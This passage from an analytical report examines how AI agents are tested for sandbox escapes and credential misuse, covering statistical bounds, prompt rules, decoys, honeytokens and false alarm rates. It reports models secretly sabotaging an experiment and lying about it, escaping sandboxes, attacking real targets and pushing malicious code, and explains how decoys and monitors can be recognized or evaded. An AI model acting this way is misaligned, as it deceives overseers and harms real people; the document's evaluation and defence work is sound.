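None of the six models was clean on Siren without safeguards, but five of them had no misaligned use once Anthropic added rules and other protections. It is tempting to read a zero as proof of good behavior. Suppose an agent goes through 1,700 independent trials without misusing anything, and let p be its true rate of misuse in such trials. The chance of seeing no misuse at all is (1 − p)^1700. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

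(1 − p)^1700 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1700) ≈ 0.18%

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is approximately 3/n. For 1,700 clean trials, this makes rates above roughly one in 570 implausible. It does not rule out a rate of one in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would still have about an 18% chance of passing all 1,700 trials. A bound of one in a million would require about three million clean trials.

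The trials in a real test are not independent, however. Siren builds its 1,700 scenarios from only 26 sandboxes, so each sandbox appears in about 65 of them, and an agent that doesn't notice the gap in one scenario may well miss it in the other 64. A standard rough correction for this replaces n with a smaller effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of scenarios in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 65 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios give about as much information as 230 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.18% to about 1.3%. If all the scenarios in a sandbox always came out the same way, there would be only 26 independent results, and the bound would be about 11%. Scenarios also overlap when they use related tasks or the same tempters. A developer who wants a tighter bound would therefore gain more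 from new kinds of sandbox than from another thousand combinations of existing parts.

Many staged tests are much smaller. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models from several developers in simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, the agent works on a fictional research project and objects to an experiment, but its team decides to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 took a covert action in one. The other ten models took no covert action in their combined 200 runs. For each of those ten, zero in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, by the same calculation. Pooling the 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten models, and one of them could have a much higher rate.

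Lynch and colleagues also introduced a bias by developing the scenario through trial and error against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they had not found the version that would make it misbehave, so they decline to rank the models. Siren's fixed scenarios make comparisons between models fairer, although a fixed set can still suit one model better than another.

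The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, however large the test is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the newly disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

### Temptation beyond ordinary work

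Critics can fairly object that few real sandboxes have a hole with a useful password behind it. Anthropic agrees that Siren's percentages are not estimates of how often its agents misbehave in use. The rate in use depends on two things:

rate in use = P(such an opportunity arises) × P(misuse, given the opportunity)

Siren measures only how often an agent misuses an opportunity once it arises. If one session in 10,000 offered a comparable opportunity, a misuse rate of 1.6% would mean one case in 625,000 sessions. A developer that runs a million sessions a day would still see one or two cases daily, which helps explain why the designers test for behavior that looks rare. Nobody has published a good figure for how often the opportunity arises, and it surely differs between careful and careless companies.

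Siren's results suggest that pressure in the scenarios is not what makes agents misbehave, which weakens the objection. According to Faisal, removing the deadlines and the warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Operators routinely write such sentences in ordinary instructions. Leaving out deadlines therefore does not make an office much safer than Siren, and an office that tells its agent to look everywhere may be just as tempting.

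An agent may also recognize an overdone scenario as a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. O'Rahilly replies that in other experiments Claude behaved more responsibly when it believed a scenario was real. If that holds for Siren, the test overstates the danger, but an agent that hides its intentions during tests would lead the test to understate it.

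### Misalignment or zeal

An agent that looks outside its sandbox may only be trying to do its job. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task they were given. In the invoice scenario, the assistant might open the administrator's folder because it was searching for the cause of the failure, and might not know that a boundary existed. Opening the folder is a deviation, because the task didn't call for it, but it is weak evidence that the assistant has an aim of its own.

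The designers address this by counting misaligned use separately. At most about one in 13 of the newest models' trips outside ended in misaligned use. Even then, the agent may have been pursuing its assigned task by means that its principals would reject. Anthropic uses "misaligned" in this broad sense, as it did for the four break-ins, so Siren's 25.8% for Mythos 5 is not a rate of scheming.

Staged tests can help separate the two explanations because researchers can change the scenario and rerun it. An overeager agent should behave better once it has clear rules and an honest alternative. GPT-5 did so when it could ask for human help, and in Siren the models reached outside far less often after Anthropic stated the rules. An agent with a conflicting aim has less reason to change, unless it concludes from the rules that someone is watching.

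Concealment is another clue. In the research scenario that Lynch and colleagues staged, many models interfered with the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. In the run the researchers examined most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it canceled the job openly, the team would notice and probably restart it. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. Excess zeal for the assigned task doesn't explain this, because the model was working against the task. To tell a mistake from knowing misconduct, the researchers looked at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and how it behaved in nearby runs. They treated its written reasoning with caution.

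An agent may also appear to have an excuse if it wrote that the people it harmed were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by recreating UK AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a staged scene as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the scene a simulation. A developer following that advice would look for the cause and fix it when an agent misuses a password in Siren, whether or not the agent wrote that the password was fake.

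## The case for telling the agent the rules

In Siren's basic scenarios, nobody tells the agent where its boundaries are, so an agent that opens an administrator's folder may not know that it has left its sandbox. Supporters of openness want operators to tell the agent what it may use, what is off limits and that someone is watching, even if the position of each tripwire stays secret. They expect clear rules to prevent most innocent deviations, which would give a monitor better reason to suspect the ones that remain. They also expect an agent that knows about the monitoring to be more cautious. Some add that developers who routinely deceive AI systems may later find that the systems don't believe them when it matters.

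### Clear rules and innocent mistakes

Suppose an assistant has to find out why last night's invoices didn't go out. Its operator could tell it that it is working in a container, that it may read the mail logs and the invoicing program, that other users' folders are off limits even if it can open them, and that it should stop and ask if it lacks a password. If the assistant then opens the administrator's folder, it has either lost track of its instructions or ignored them, since it was told not to.

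Suppose the operator runs 10,000 such sessions. In 3,000 of them the assistant opens the folder without realizing that it shouldn't, and in ten it does so knowing that its principals would object. About one visit in 300 is then a knowing one. If clear rules prevent 90% of the innocent visits and none of the knowing ones, that share rises to one in 31. If the rules also deter half of the knowing visits, the share is one in 61. Each alarm is stronger evidence of a knowing deviation as long as the rules reduce innocent deviations by a larger proportion than knowing ones. If they reduce both equally, the operator gets fewer alarms, but each is no stronger as evidence than before.

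Anthropic's replays of the 2026 break-ins suggest that models can differ a lot in how they respond to explicit prohibitions and warnings. An explicit prohibition always stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which had apparently misunderstood its permissions, while Claude Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a way to continue even after an explicit warning that its target was real.

The rules also have to be true. According to Anthropic, the statement that Claude had no internet access was false in the four break-ins. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The layers it lists include explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for checking that a sandbox has no unintended openings, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. An operator who tells an agent that it has no internet connection should probably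 also tell it what to do if it finds one.

Even true rules have gaps. The instructions for the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police didn't mention forms. A general rule to stop when something is missing wouldn't have helped either, because the model had everything it needed to submit the form.

### Siren with the rules in the prompt

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to test three safeguards. The simplest was a short passage in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, that named the type of sandbox and listed six boundary rules. Faisal quotes one of them: "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". The second safeguard was a tool that agents could use to report weaknesses in the sandbox. The third was auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's products that checks each action before it runs. According to 杨, this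 check looks at whether a command fits what the user intended.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Sandbox and rules described in the prompt | Reaching outside fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model |
| Reporting tool | Reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Auto mode, in replays of recorded sessions | Blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96% to 100% of cases of misaligned use |
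| All three together | Agents reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios, with no misaligned use in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

The rules are a few sentences that any operator can write, yet adding them alone cut the share of scenarios in which the four newest models reached outside from 21–32% to about 2% or less. The smallest reduction, 68%, must come from one of the two older models, since it would have left a newer model at about 7% or more.

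The reporting tool gave the agent an option besides exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. A similar option had sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory coding tasks. Reporting also lets the operator learn about a weakness from an agent that didn't exploit it. But the tool has to work, and in one of the break-ins the abort command failed.

The figure for auto mode, which Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, is probably somewhat optimistic. An agent in a recording can't try another route when a command is blocked. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, so auto mode may do less well on situations that Siren doesn't contain.

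All three safeguards together reduced misaligned use by Mythos 5 from about 440 scenarios to about two. Auto mode stops an agent whether or not the agent accepts the rules, so this result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from telling the agent the rules.

For the same reason, the combined result doesn't show whether the remaining deviations are stronger evidence of misalignment. One model still reached outside in 3.7% of scenarios, or about 63, and at most about two of those cases ended in misaligned use. Auto mode would have cut short many of the harmful cases, so the low count doesn't show that the rest were harmless. A better test would turn auto mode off and compare how often reaching outside leads to misaligned use with and without the rules.

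Faisal concludes that plainly stated rules do more than any technical barrier. Siren can't support that conclusion, because its designers deliberately broke the barriers. 杨 reports Anthropic's warning that measures such as stated rules don't replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. Rules can also fail when a task gives the agent a strong incentive to break them. Strict instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on contradictory programming puzzles but made much less difference on repository tasks.

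### When decoys deter

An agent that is willing to break a rule may still hold back if it expects the operator to catch it. Suppose it finds a group of passwords, of which a share q are decoys, and it can't tell which. Taking a real one is worth B to the agent, and getting caught with a decoy costs it C. If it takes one at random, its expected gain is

(1 − q)B − qC

so it gains by acting only when (1 − q)B > qC. Decoys deter it once q exceeds B / (B + C). With B = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so it is enough if slightly more than one password in five is a decoy. If getting caught costs only as much as success is worth, more than half of the passwords have to be decoys.

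The threshold depends on the rest of the monitoring. If decoy alarms work only half the time, the expected penalty for touching a decoy is halved, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to a third. If the alarms always work and the operator also notices one in ten thefts of real passwords, it falls to about 0.11. An agent that needs several passwords runs a greater risk than one that needs only one. When 10% are decoys, an agent that takes three has about a 27% chance of touching at least one, which is enough to deter it.

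For deterrence, q is the share of decoys the agent expects, whatever the true share is. Secret decoys can catch an agent that doesn't suspect them, but they can't deter it. This is the main argument for announcing that decoys exist, which can be done without revealing where they are.

The condition assumes that the agent compares risks and benefits at least roughly, and that it cares about something that getting caught would damage. An agent with plans beyond the current session might fear that its developer would retrain or withdraw it. An overeager agent that cares only about today's task has little to lose, because if the operator catches it, it fails a task that it would also have failed without the password. C is therefore close to zero, and almost no share of decoys is high enough to deter it. An agent that follows planted instructions is similar, because the attacker who wrote them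 loses very little when the agent gets caught.

Deterrence should work best on agents that pursue their own aims over a long period, which are the ones safety researchers worry about most, while clear rules should work best on agents that are confused or overeager. Siren's prompt described the sandbox and its limits, so its results are evidence about clear instructions but little evidence about whether agents behave better because they know someone is watching.

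### Attackers who knew about the decoys

Some evidence on announced decoys comes from people. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues asked more than 130 red teamers (professionals who attack networks to test them) to penetrate a network over two days. The four conditions varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told about deceptive defenses.

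| | Participants not told of deception | Participants told of deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | Ordinary network | Bluff |
| Decoys | Secret decoys | Announced decoys |

An even split would put a little over 30 people in each condition. Ferguson-Walter (2020), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, calls the decoy systems "cyber deception" and false information that they are present "psychological deception". The bluff condition is useful because attackers had no decoys to run into, so any effect must come from their beliefs.

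*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reviews a series of experiments with decoys and concludes that deception works against experienced red teamers, slowing their progress, confusing them and setting off alarms. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, a 2021 analysis of the Tularosa data, compared the four conditions and found that the decoys and the information each influenced the attackers, and that the two together had the greatest effect.

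This is encouraging for an operator who worries that announcing decoys would make them useless. It is weaker evidence for the deterrence condition, because the participants were doing a job and faced no real penalty if an alarm went off. The announcement probably worked by making them doubt what they saw. An AI agent might not react the same way, because it doesn't get tired or frustrated over two days and can examine far more of a network in that time than a person can.

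An operator who only bluffs about decoys avoids the work of building them, but an agent that searches widely and finds none has reason to stop believing the warning, and possibly the operator's other statements as well.

### Honesty toward systems under test

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden makes the broader argument about trust. If people accidentally create AI systems with ambitious goals that conflict with their own, the two sides might still make deals that benefit both. For instance, a developer could offer a system computing time in exchange for evidence that it is misaligned. The system would have to believe the offer, but it would have good reason not to, because developers control what it sees and remembers and already routinely test such systems with invented situations. It might reveal its aims and then find that the offer was part of an experiment.

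Finnveden proposes three policies, which a developer could adopt separately or together. The first is never to deceive AI systems about deals, and to avoid tests that closely resemble a genuine offer. The second is an "honesty string", a published sequence of characters that the developer uses only when everything it tells the model is true. The developer would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages so that outsiders couldn't abuse it. The third is a promise to compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if they acted on false information. The developer would save its models and records so that it could later work out what it owed.

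Finnveden's essay accepts honeypot tests. Finnveden thinks they differ enough from negotiations that a simple policy could permit deception in the tests and forbid it in negotiations. Developers could also get most of the benefit without strict deception by telling AI systems that some of what they have seen about tests and safety measures is false, without saying which parts. The systems would then be uncertain, but nobody would have misled them about the practice itself.

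Finnveden is more troubled by open-ended behavioral experiments, which put models in all kinds of strange situations to learn how they generalize from their training. If a model comes to expect endless invented situations, it may doubt every situation it meets, including a sincere offer. Finnveden still considers these experiments too valuable to give up, so the proposals reserve a limited set of occasions on which people tell the truth.

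Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on the proposal and starts from the same difficulty. People routinely lie to AI systems in red-teaming and behavioral evaluations, so a system that receives an offer might suspect that someone has manipulated its assessment of the situation.

Anthropic also leaves room for staged tests in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In the January 2026 version, the company writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to run for real. Anthropic hopes to find ways for Claude to trust it when it matters. It also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

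The argument from future deals is speculative. It applies only if AI systems develop stable aims, can bargain over them, and can tell a company that keeps its word from one that doesn't. A more immediate problem is that a model used to staged situations may treat a real one as staged. Mythos 5 did this when it published a malicious package on the real internet, although it isn't clear that earlier tests had taught it to. Anyone who runs many honeypot tests has reason to watch for this effect, whatever they think about deals with AI systems.

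### Good behavior under observation

The main objection to openness is that it may suppress misconduct without revealing the disposition behind it. Suppose one agent leaves the administrator's folder alone because it accepts the rule, and another does so because it knows that someone is watching. Their logs would be identical, so although the operator has prevented a deviation in both cases, they would not learn that the second agent would open the folder on an unmonitored machine. This is a serious drawback in an environment meant to make misaligned behavior easy to notice.

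During UK AISI's cyber exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Putting an explicit notice about monitoring in every prompt would make such disputes harder to resolve.

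Supporters can answer that an operator of a deployed system mainly wants to prevent harm and should state the rules. In a test, a developer can run the same scenario without rules, with rules, and with rules plus a notice about monitoring. If the rules reduce reaching outside from 30% to 5% and the notice reduces it to 1%, the further drop probably reflects cases where the agent understood the rule but obeyed it only when it thought someone was watching. That would be worrying, and an operator who always announced the monitoring would never see it. None of the three versions requires the developer to lie, because leaving out a notice doesn't promise that nobody is watching.

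A developer could also tell its models that some of the tempting opportunities they meet are staged, without saying which. The deterrence condition then applies with q as the share of tempting opportunities that are tests. That share could be very high, since real opportunities are rare and staged ones are easy to create. If 99% are staged and the agent can't tell them apart, it gains by acting only if success would benefit it more than 99 times as much as getting caught would harm it. Stealing a password would rarely be worth that much, but a lasting escape from human control might be, so this kind of deterrence is weakest where a failure would do the most damage.

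## Do the alarms catch misconduct without too many false ones?

An alarm system can fail by missing misconduct, or by going off so often during honest work that people stop checking the alarms. Its hit rate is the share of real deviations that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise one. Developers and vendors published several hit rates for decoys in 2026, most of them high. They seem to have published much less about false alarms, which matter a lot because misconduct is rare.

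### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose an agent comes across m real credentials and k decoys that look just like them, and tries one at random. It then picks a decoy with probability k/(m + k). This is the same simple model that Chauhan and Revankar use to estimate the chance of detection. An agent that needs several credentials runs a greater risk. If it tries n of them without repeating any, the chance that at least one is a decoy is

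1 − C(m, n) / C(m + k, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five real credentials and five decoys, one pick hits a decoy 50% of the time. There are 120 ways to pick three, and only 10 of them avoid every decoy, so three picks hit one 92% of the time. Unreliable sensors lower these figures. If each decoy's alarm fails one time in five, three picks raise an alarm about 82% of the time.

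In the same setup, an agent that keeps trying credentials until it hits a decoy and triggers the alarm first uses an average of m/(k + 1) real ones, where m is the number of real credentials and k is the number of decoys. With five of each, the average is 0.83, and half the time the agent uses at least one real credential before the alarm. With five real credentials and 20 decoys, the average falls to 0.24. An operator may therefore want more decoys than the hit rate alone would justify.

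Real agents choose credentials by name and location rather than at random, so an agent might always try a decoy labeled as the backup administrator's key and never open one in a forgotten folder. An agent that can recognize decoys could bring the hit rate close to zero. But if all ten credentials are in one file and the alarm reacts to reading, an agent that opens the file immediately sets off the alarm. An operator can use the formulas to plan, but only tests can measure how often agents touch decoys.

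### Replaying the escapes from Siren

Anthropic's honeytokens block an agent's next request after the agent reads one, and the company tested them on recorded sessions from Siren. Of 1,753 sessions, 1,294 contained an escape, and Pogorelec reports that honeytokens would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those (93.4%). In 11 of the 1,209, the block would have come after the model had already seen the secret. Excluding those lowers the rate to 92.6%.

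As with auto mode, a replay can't show what an agent would do after a block. The researchers also recorded an escape only when a tripwire outside the inner sandbox fired. The 1,294 sessions therefore exclude any escape that didn't trigger a tripwire, so the true hit rate could be lower than 93%.

The sandboxes probably made the honeytokens look more effective. Each had a deliberate weakness, such as a misconfiguration, a logic bug or a publicly disclosed vulnerability, so the researchers knew where an agent was likely to come out. An operator who doesn't know about a hole has to guess where to put the honeytoken. There were also only 26 sandboxes, and most of the 85 misses may have come from a few of them. An operator whose system resembles one of those few could have a much lower hit rate.

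Such weaknesses also occur outside Siren. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's review of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, although none of these cases compromised an outside system. The replay is good evidence that an agent that escapes and looks around will soon read a string planted nearby, but weaker evidence that an operator will have planted one in the right place.

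### Attacking agents and human intruders

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has run the largest trials with live agents. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes the company's November 2026 test using a version of ARTEX, an attack program in which several AI agents plan and carry out a break-in after someone sets them a goal. The agents started with limited permissions in a replica of a company's Amazon cloud account, where Tracebit had planted canaries and nine traps meant to mislead or delay an attacker. One trap was a fake security report that labeled vulnerable resources as honeypots. The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs.

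| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

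If the runs were independent, detecting misconduct in 59 out of 59 makes a miss rate above about 5% implausible, by the same calculation used earlier for clean test results. But all the runs took place in the same kind of environment, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Every run raised an alarm, but the agents still reached an objective in 11 of them, compared with 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps. Most of that improvement probably comes from the traps, because canaries alerted the defender but did little to stop the attack. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), which used the same kind of environment, agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs, all of which had ordinary canaries.

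An earlier Tracebit benchmark, from June, covered ten models and 951 attack runs, of which the company scored 599. Tracebit reports that 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator rights had touched a canary before their first critical action. The figure excludes agents that never gained those rights, although a Tracebit webinar announcement applies it to the runs in general.

Tracebit calls itself "naturally biased", and its tests also have technical limits. The October comparison used about ten runs per model and scenario, and excluded refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures. While building the test range, Tracebit found that agents had spotted its imitation of Amazon's cloud, used footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that its scoring code missed. The results also vary with the attacking software. With all nine traps in place, Astra reached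 an objective in eight of ten runs in October but in none of the ten November runs with ARTEX.

These results are difficult to apply to misaligned agents mainly because Tracebit told its agents to investigate an unfamiliar network. The agents had to search widely, so n in the formula was large. A coding agent that already knows its repository and wants one particular file may touch only that file. The trials are therefore good evidence about outside attackers, and probably about agents following planted instructions to look for secrets, but weak evidence about an agent that misbehaves in an environment it knows.

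Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) studied the same question with human intruders in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*. They ran two user studies on masqueraders, who use another person's account. They placed decoys among the account owner's files and examined how the desirable properties of a decoy conflict. Their sensor reacted to anything that loaded a decoy into memory, including copying or compressing it. Well-placed decoys exposed every masquerader within ten minutes, and more than 40% of them within the first minute.

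An AI agent can do a lot in ten minutes. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) cites a reconstruction of the intrusion into Hugging Face that counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in four and a half days. That averages about 27 actions every ten minutes. The masquerader study also has the same limitation as Tracebit's trials, because the masqueraders did not know the files they searched.

### Why most alarms can be false

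A high hit rate is easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter, since an alarm that goes off in every session misses nothing. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why false alarms usually matter more than misses. If deviations make up a share p of sessions, the hit rate is H and the false alarm rate is F, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

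P(deviation given an alarm) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, almost every session is harmless, so even a small F produces more false alarms than there are deviations. Suppose an operator runs a million sessions, and 100 of them contain a deviation. The table uses invented but plausible rates to compare a set of decoys with a model that reads every transcript.

| | Model that reads every transcript | Decoys |
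|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deviations caught | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 83% |

The transcript reader catches nearly twice as many deviations as the decoys, but someone has to check about 112 alarms for each deviation it catches. Five in six decoy alarms are real, but the decoys miss 50 deviations, while the transcript reader misses 10. This comparison is the best argument for decoys, and it depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

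Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that never misses can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be true. Lowering its hit rate to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only to 58%, but raising its false alarm rate to one in 1,000, with a perfect hit rate, reduces the share to about 2%.

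People stop responding to alarms that are mostly false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggest that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. By that standard, no human team would keep using the transcript reader in the table, even if it had time to check all 10,089 alarms.

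AI reviewers have changed this part of the argument since 2000. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, only about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts was a real case. Claude could read all 9.2 million, which would have been too many for people. A reviewing model doesn't get tired, although it can wrongly clear an agent that gives a bad excuse. It also costs money to run, and an operator who wants to stop an agent in time can't wait for a long review.

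With the decoys in the table, 99.995% of the sessions that raise no alarm are harmless, but the figure would be 99.99% even if the decoys were disconnected. Axelsson saw no cause for concern, because nearly every record without an alarm is innocent. That seems too relaxed for AI agents, since one of the 50 missed deviations might be serious, and the operator can learn almost nothing from a quiet month about whether the sensors work.

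Changes in the number of alerts can mislead too. Gans models a defender who plants honeytokens and an intruder who can spend effort to check whether a credential is real. Over part of the range of difficulty, making checks easier reduces the number of decoys the intruder triggers without reducing attacks on genuine resources. An operator who sees fewer alerts might wrongly conclude that the system has become safer. Staging a known number of deviations and counting how many raise an alarm would be more informative.

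### How often decoys misfire

The assumption of one false alarm per 100,000 sessions needs testing. *Honeypots for AI Agents* puts the false alarm rate of honeypots "near zero", because nobody has a legitimate use for a fake machine. This reasoning is more convincing for people than for agents. A person rarely opens hidden credential folders without a reason, but the same essay warns that a well-behaved agent may open credential files while gathering context. Tracebit writes that coding agents on engineers' laptops "read everything they can reach, including canaries". The company benefits when customers trust canary alerts, so its admission that ordinary agents cause false alarms is fairly strong evidence.

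If one session in 100 includes an honest search of the whole disk, and each search sets off a decoy that reacts to reading, a million sessions produce about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true falls from 83% to 0.5%. The decoys are then worse than the transcript reader, because they raise as many false alarms and catch fewer deviations. For at least half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate has to stay below about one in 20,000 sessions.

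An alarm that triggers only when someone uses the credential avoids most of these false alarms, because a search that merely prints a false key doesn't set it off. But the operator loses the early warning, and an agent that copies real files without trying any key raises no alarm.

Placing the decoys outside the agent's sandbox seems likely to reduce false alarms. An honest search of the disk then covers only what the sandbox contains, and the agent has to cross a boundary to reach a decoy. This is why Anthropic's design can raise an alarm when an agent only reads a decoy. The approach doesn't help when an agent runs on a developer's laptop with all of the developer's permissions, as many coding agents do.

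Tracebit's remedy is to teach approved agents to avoid canaries. Its product, which covered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at launch, labels each alert involving AI activity by whether the agent was approved. This suits a company worried about outside attackers but poorly serves one worried about its own agents, because an approved agent with a conflicting aim would know what to avoid. Staff might also learn to dismiss alerts about approved agents, which are the alerts a company worried about misalignment should examine most closely.

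People can also set off alarms by accident on shared machines. In the example, ten colleagues trying a false key for legitimate work would account for the entire assumed false alarm rate. The essay recommends dedicated environments for agents, which also make it easier to tell who set off an alarm. A canary alert in Amazon's cloud identifies the account that touched the decoy, but if an agent works under its developer's account, the alert doesn't show whether the agent or the developer did it.

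None of the trials described above measured the false alarm rate, because Tracebit's runs were all attacks and Siren's scenarios all had a deliberate hole. An operator could measure it fairly easily by planting decoys around agents that do ordinary work and investigating every alarm for a few months. At a rate of one in 100,000 sessions, that many sessions would produce about one false alarm, so even a modest trial could show whether the true rate is ten or a hundred times higher.

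A true alarm also doesn't necessarily mean the agent is misaligned. In Siren, at most about one in 13 of the newest models' trips outside the sandbox ended in misaligned use. If the same share held for the 50 deviations the decoys caught, at most about four of the 60 alarms would involve misaligned behavior. The rest of the 50 would involve carelessness or excess zeal, and the other ten alarms would be false. An operator might want to know about all 50 deviations, but staff who assume that an alarm means a scheming agent will usually be wrong.

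Decoys also compete with other security work for people's time. Zeltser (2026), who has followed several waves of enthusiasm for decoys, considers defenders' limited attention the deciding factor in whether organizations adopt them (*Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*). Most organizations have treated decoys as optional, and Zeltser hasn't seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them. Zeltser proposes adding decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, including work on secrets and AI agents. That may also reduce false alarms, since the people who manage an agent's credentials know best which ones it should never touch.

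### Sabotage within permitted work

All the hit rates so far are for agents that went somewhere they shouldn't. The main weakness in the case for decoys is that an agent can also do harm with the files and tools its task requires. For example, an assistant asked to edit totals.py can deliberately put an error in it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its team's experiment in a staged workplace, decoy passwords elsewhere on the system would probably not have triggered an alarm.

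If a share s of all deviations crosses into an area with decoys, and the decoys catch a share h of those, the overall hit rate is

H = s × h

Suppose decoys catch 93% of escapes, as in Anthropic's replay, and 60% of deviations involve an escape. Decoys then catch 56% of all deviations. Adding more can raise the share of escapes caught, but even perfect decoys could not catch more than 60% of deviations, because the rest involve no escape. No trial has measured what share of deviations involve an escape, and it is probably lowest for the agents that worry safety researchers most. An overeager agent escapes to get something it needs, while an agent that wants to sabotage a piece of work already has access to it.

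Other detectors cover this gap, but they bring back the problem of false alarms. Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which looks for behavior defined in advance as wrong, from anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual for a given user. Anomaly detection could find abuse of legitimate privileges that is hard to describe in a rule. But an attacker may gradually teach the detector to accept bad behavior as normal. A coding agent's tasks also vary so much from day to day that much of its honest work would look unusual.

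Ben Salem and Stolfo turned to decoys partly because earlier methods that profiled users' behavior had high false alarm rates. Their own profiler of search behavior caught every masquerader with a false alarm rate of 1.12%. If that rate applied to each session, a million sessions would produce about 11,200 false alarms. They proposed combining the profiler with decoys, so that an unusual search counts for more if the user also opens a decoy. This combination works for theft, but decoys can't confirm a suspicion that an agent is sabotaging its own assigned file, because the agent never opens one.

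Reading the work itself is the most direct approach, but it is unreliable so far. Claude monitors missed much of the cheating on contradictory coding tasks in real repositories. Suppose a monitor catches half of all sabotage and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If 100 sessions in a million involve sabotage, only about one alarm in 200 is real. Developers can do better when they can check the result independently, such as with tests the agent has never seen or a second agent doing the same job separately. A hidden test with the right invoice would expose the error in totals.py without anyone having to judge whether the agent made it on purpose.

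### From alarm to response

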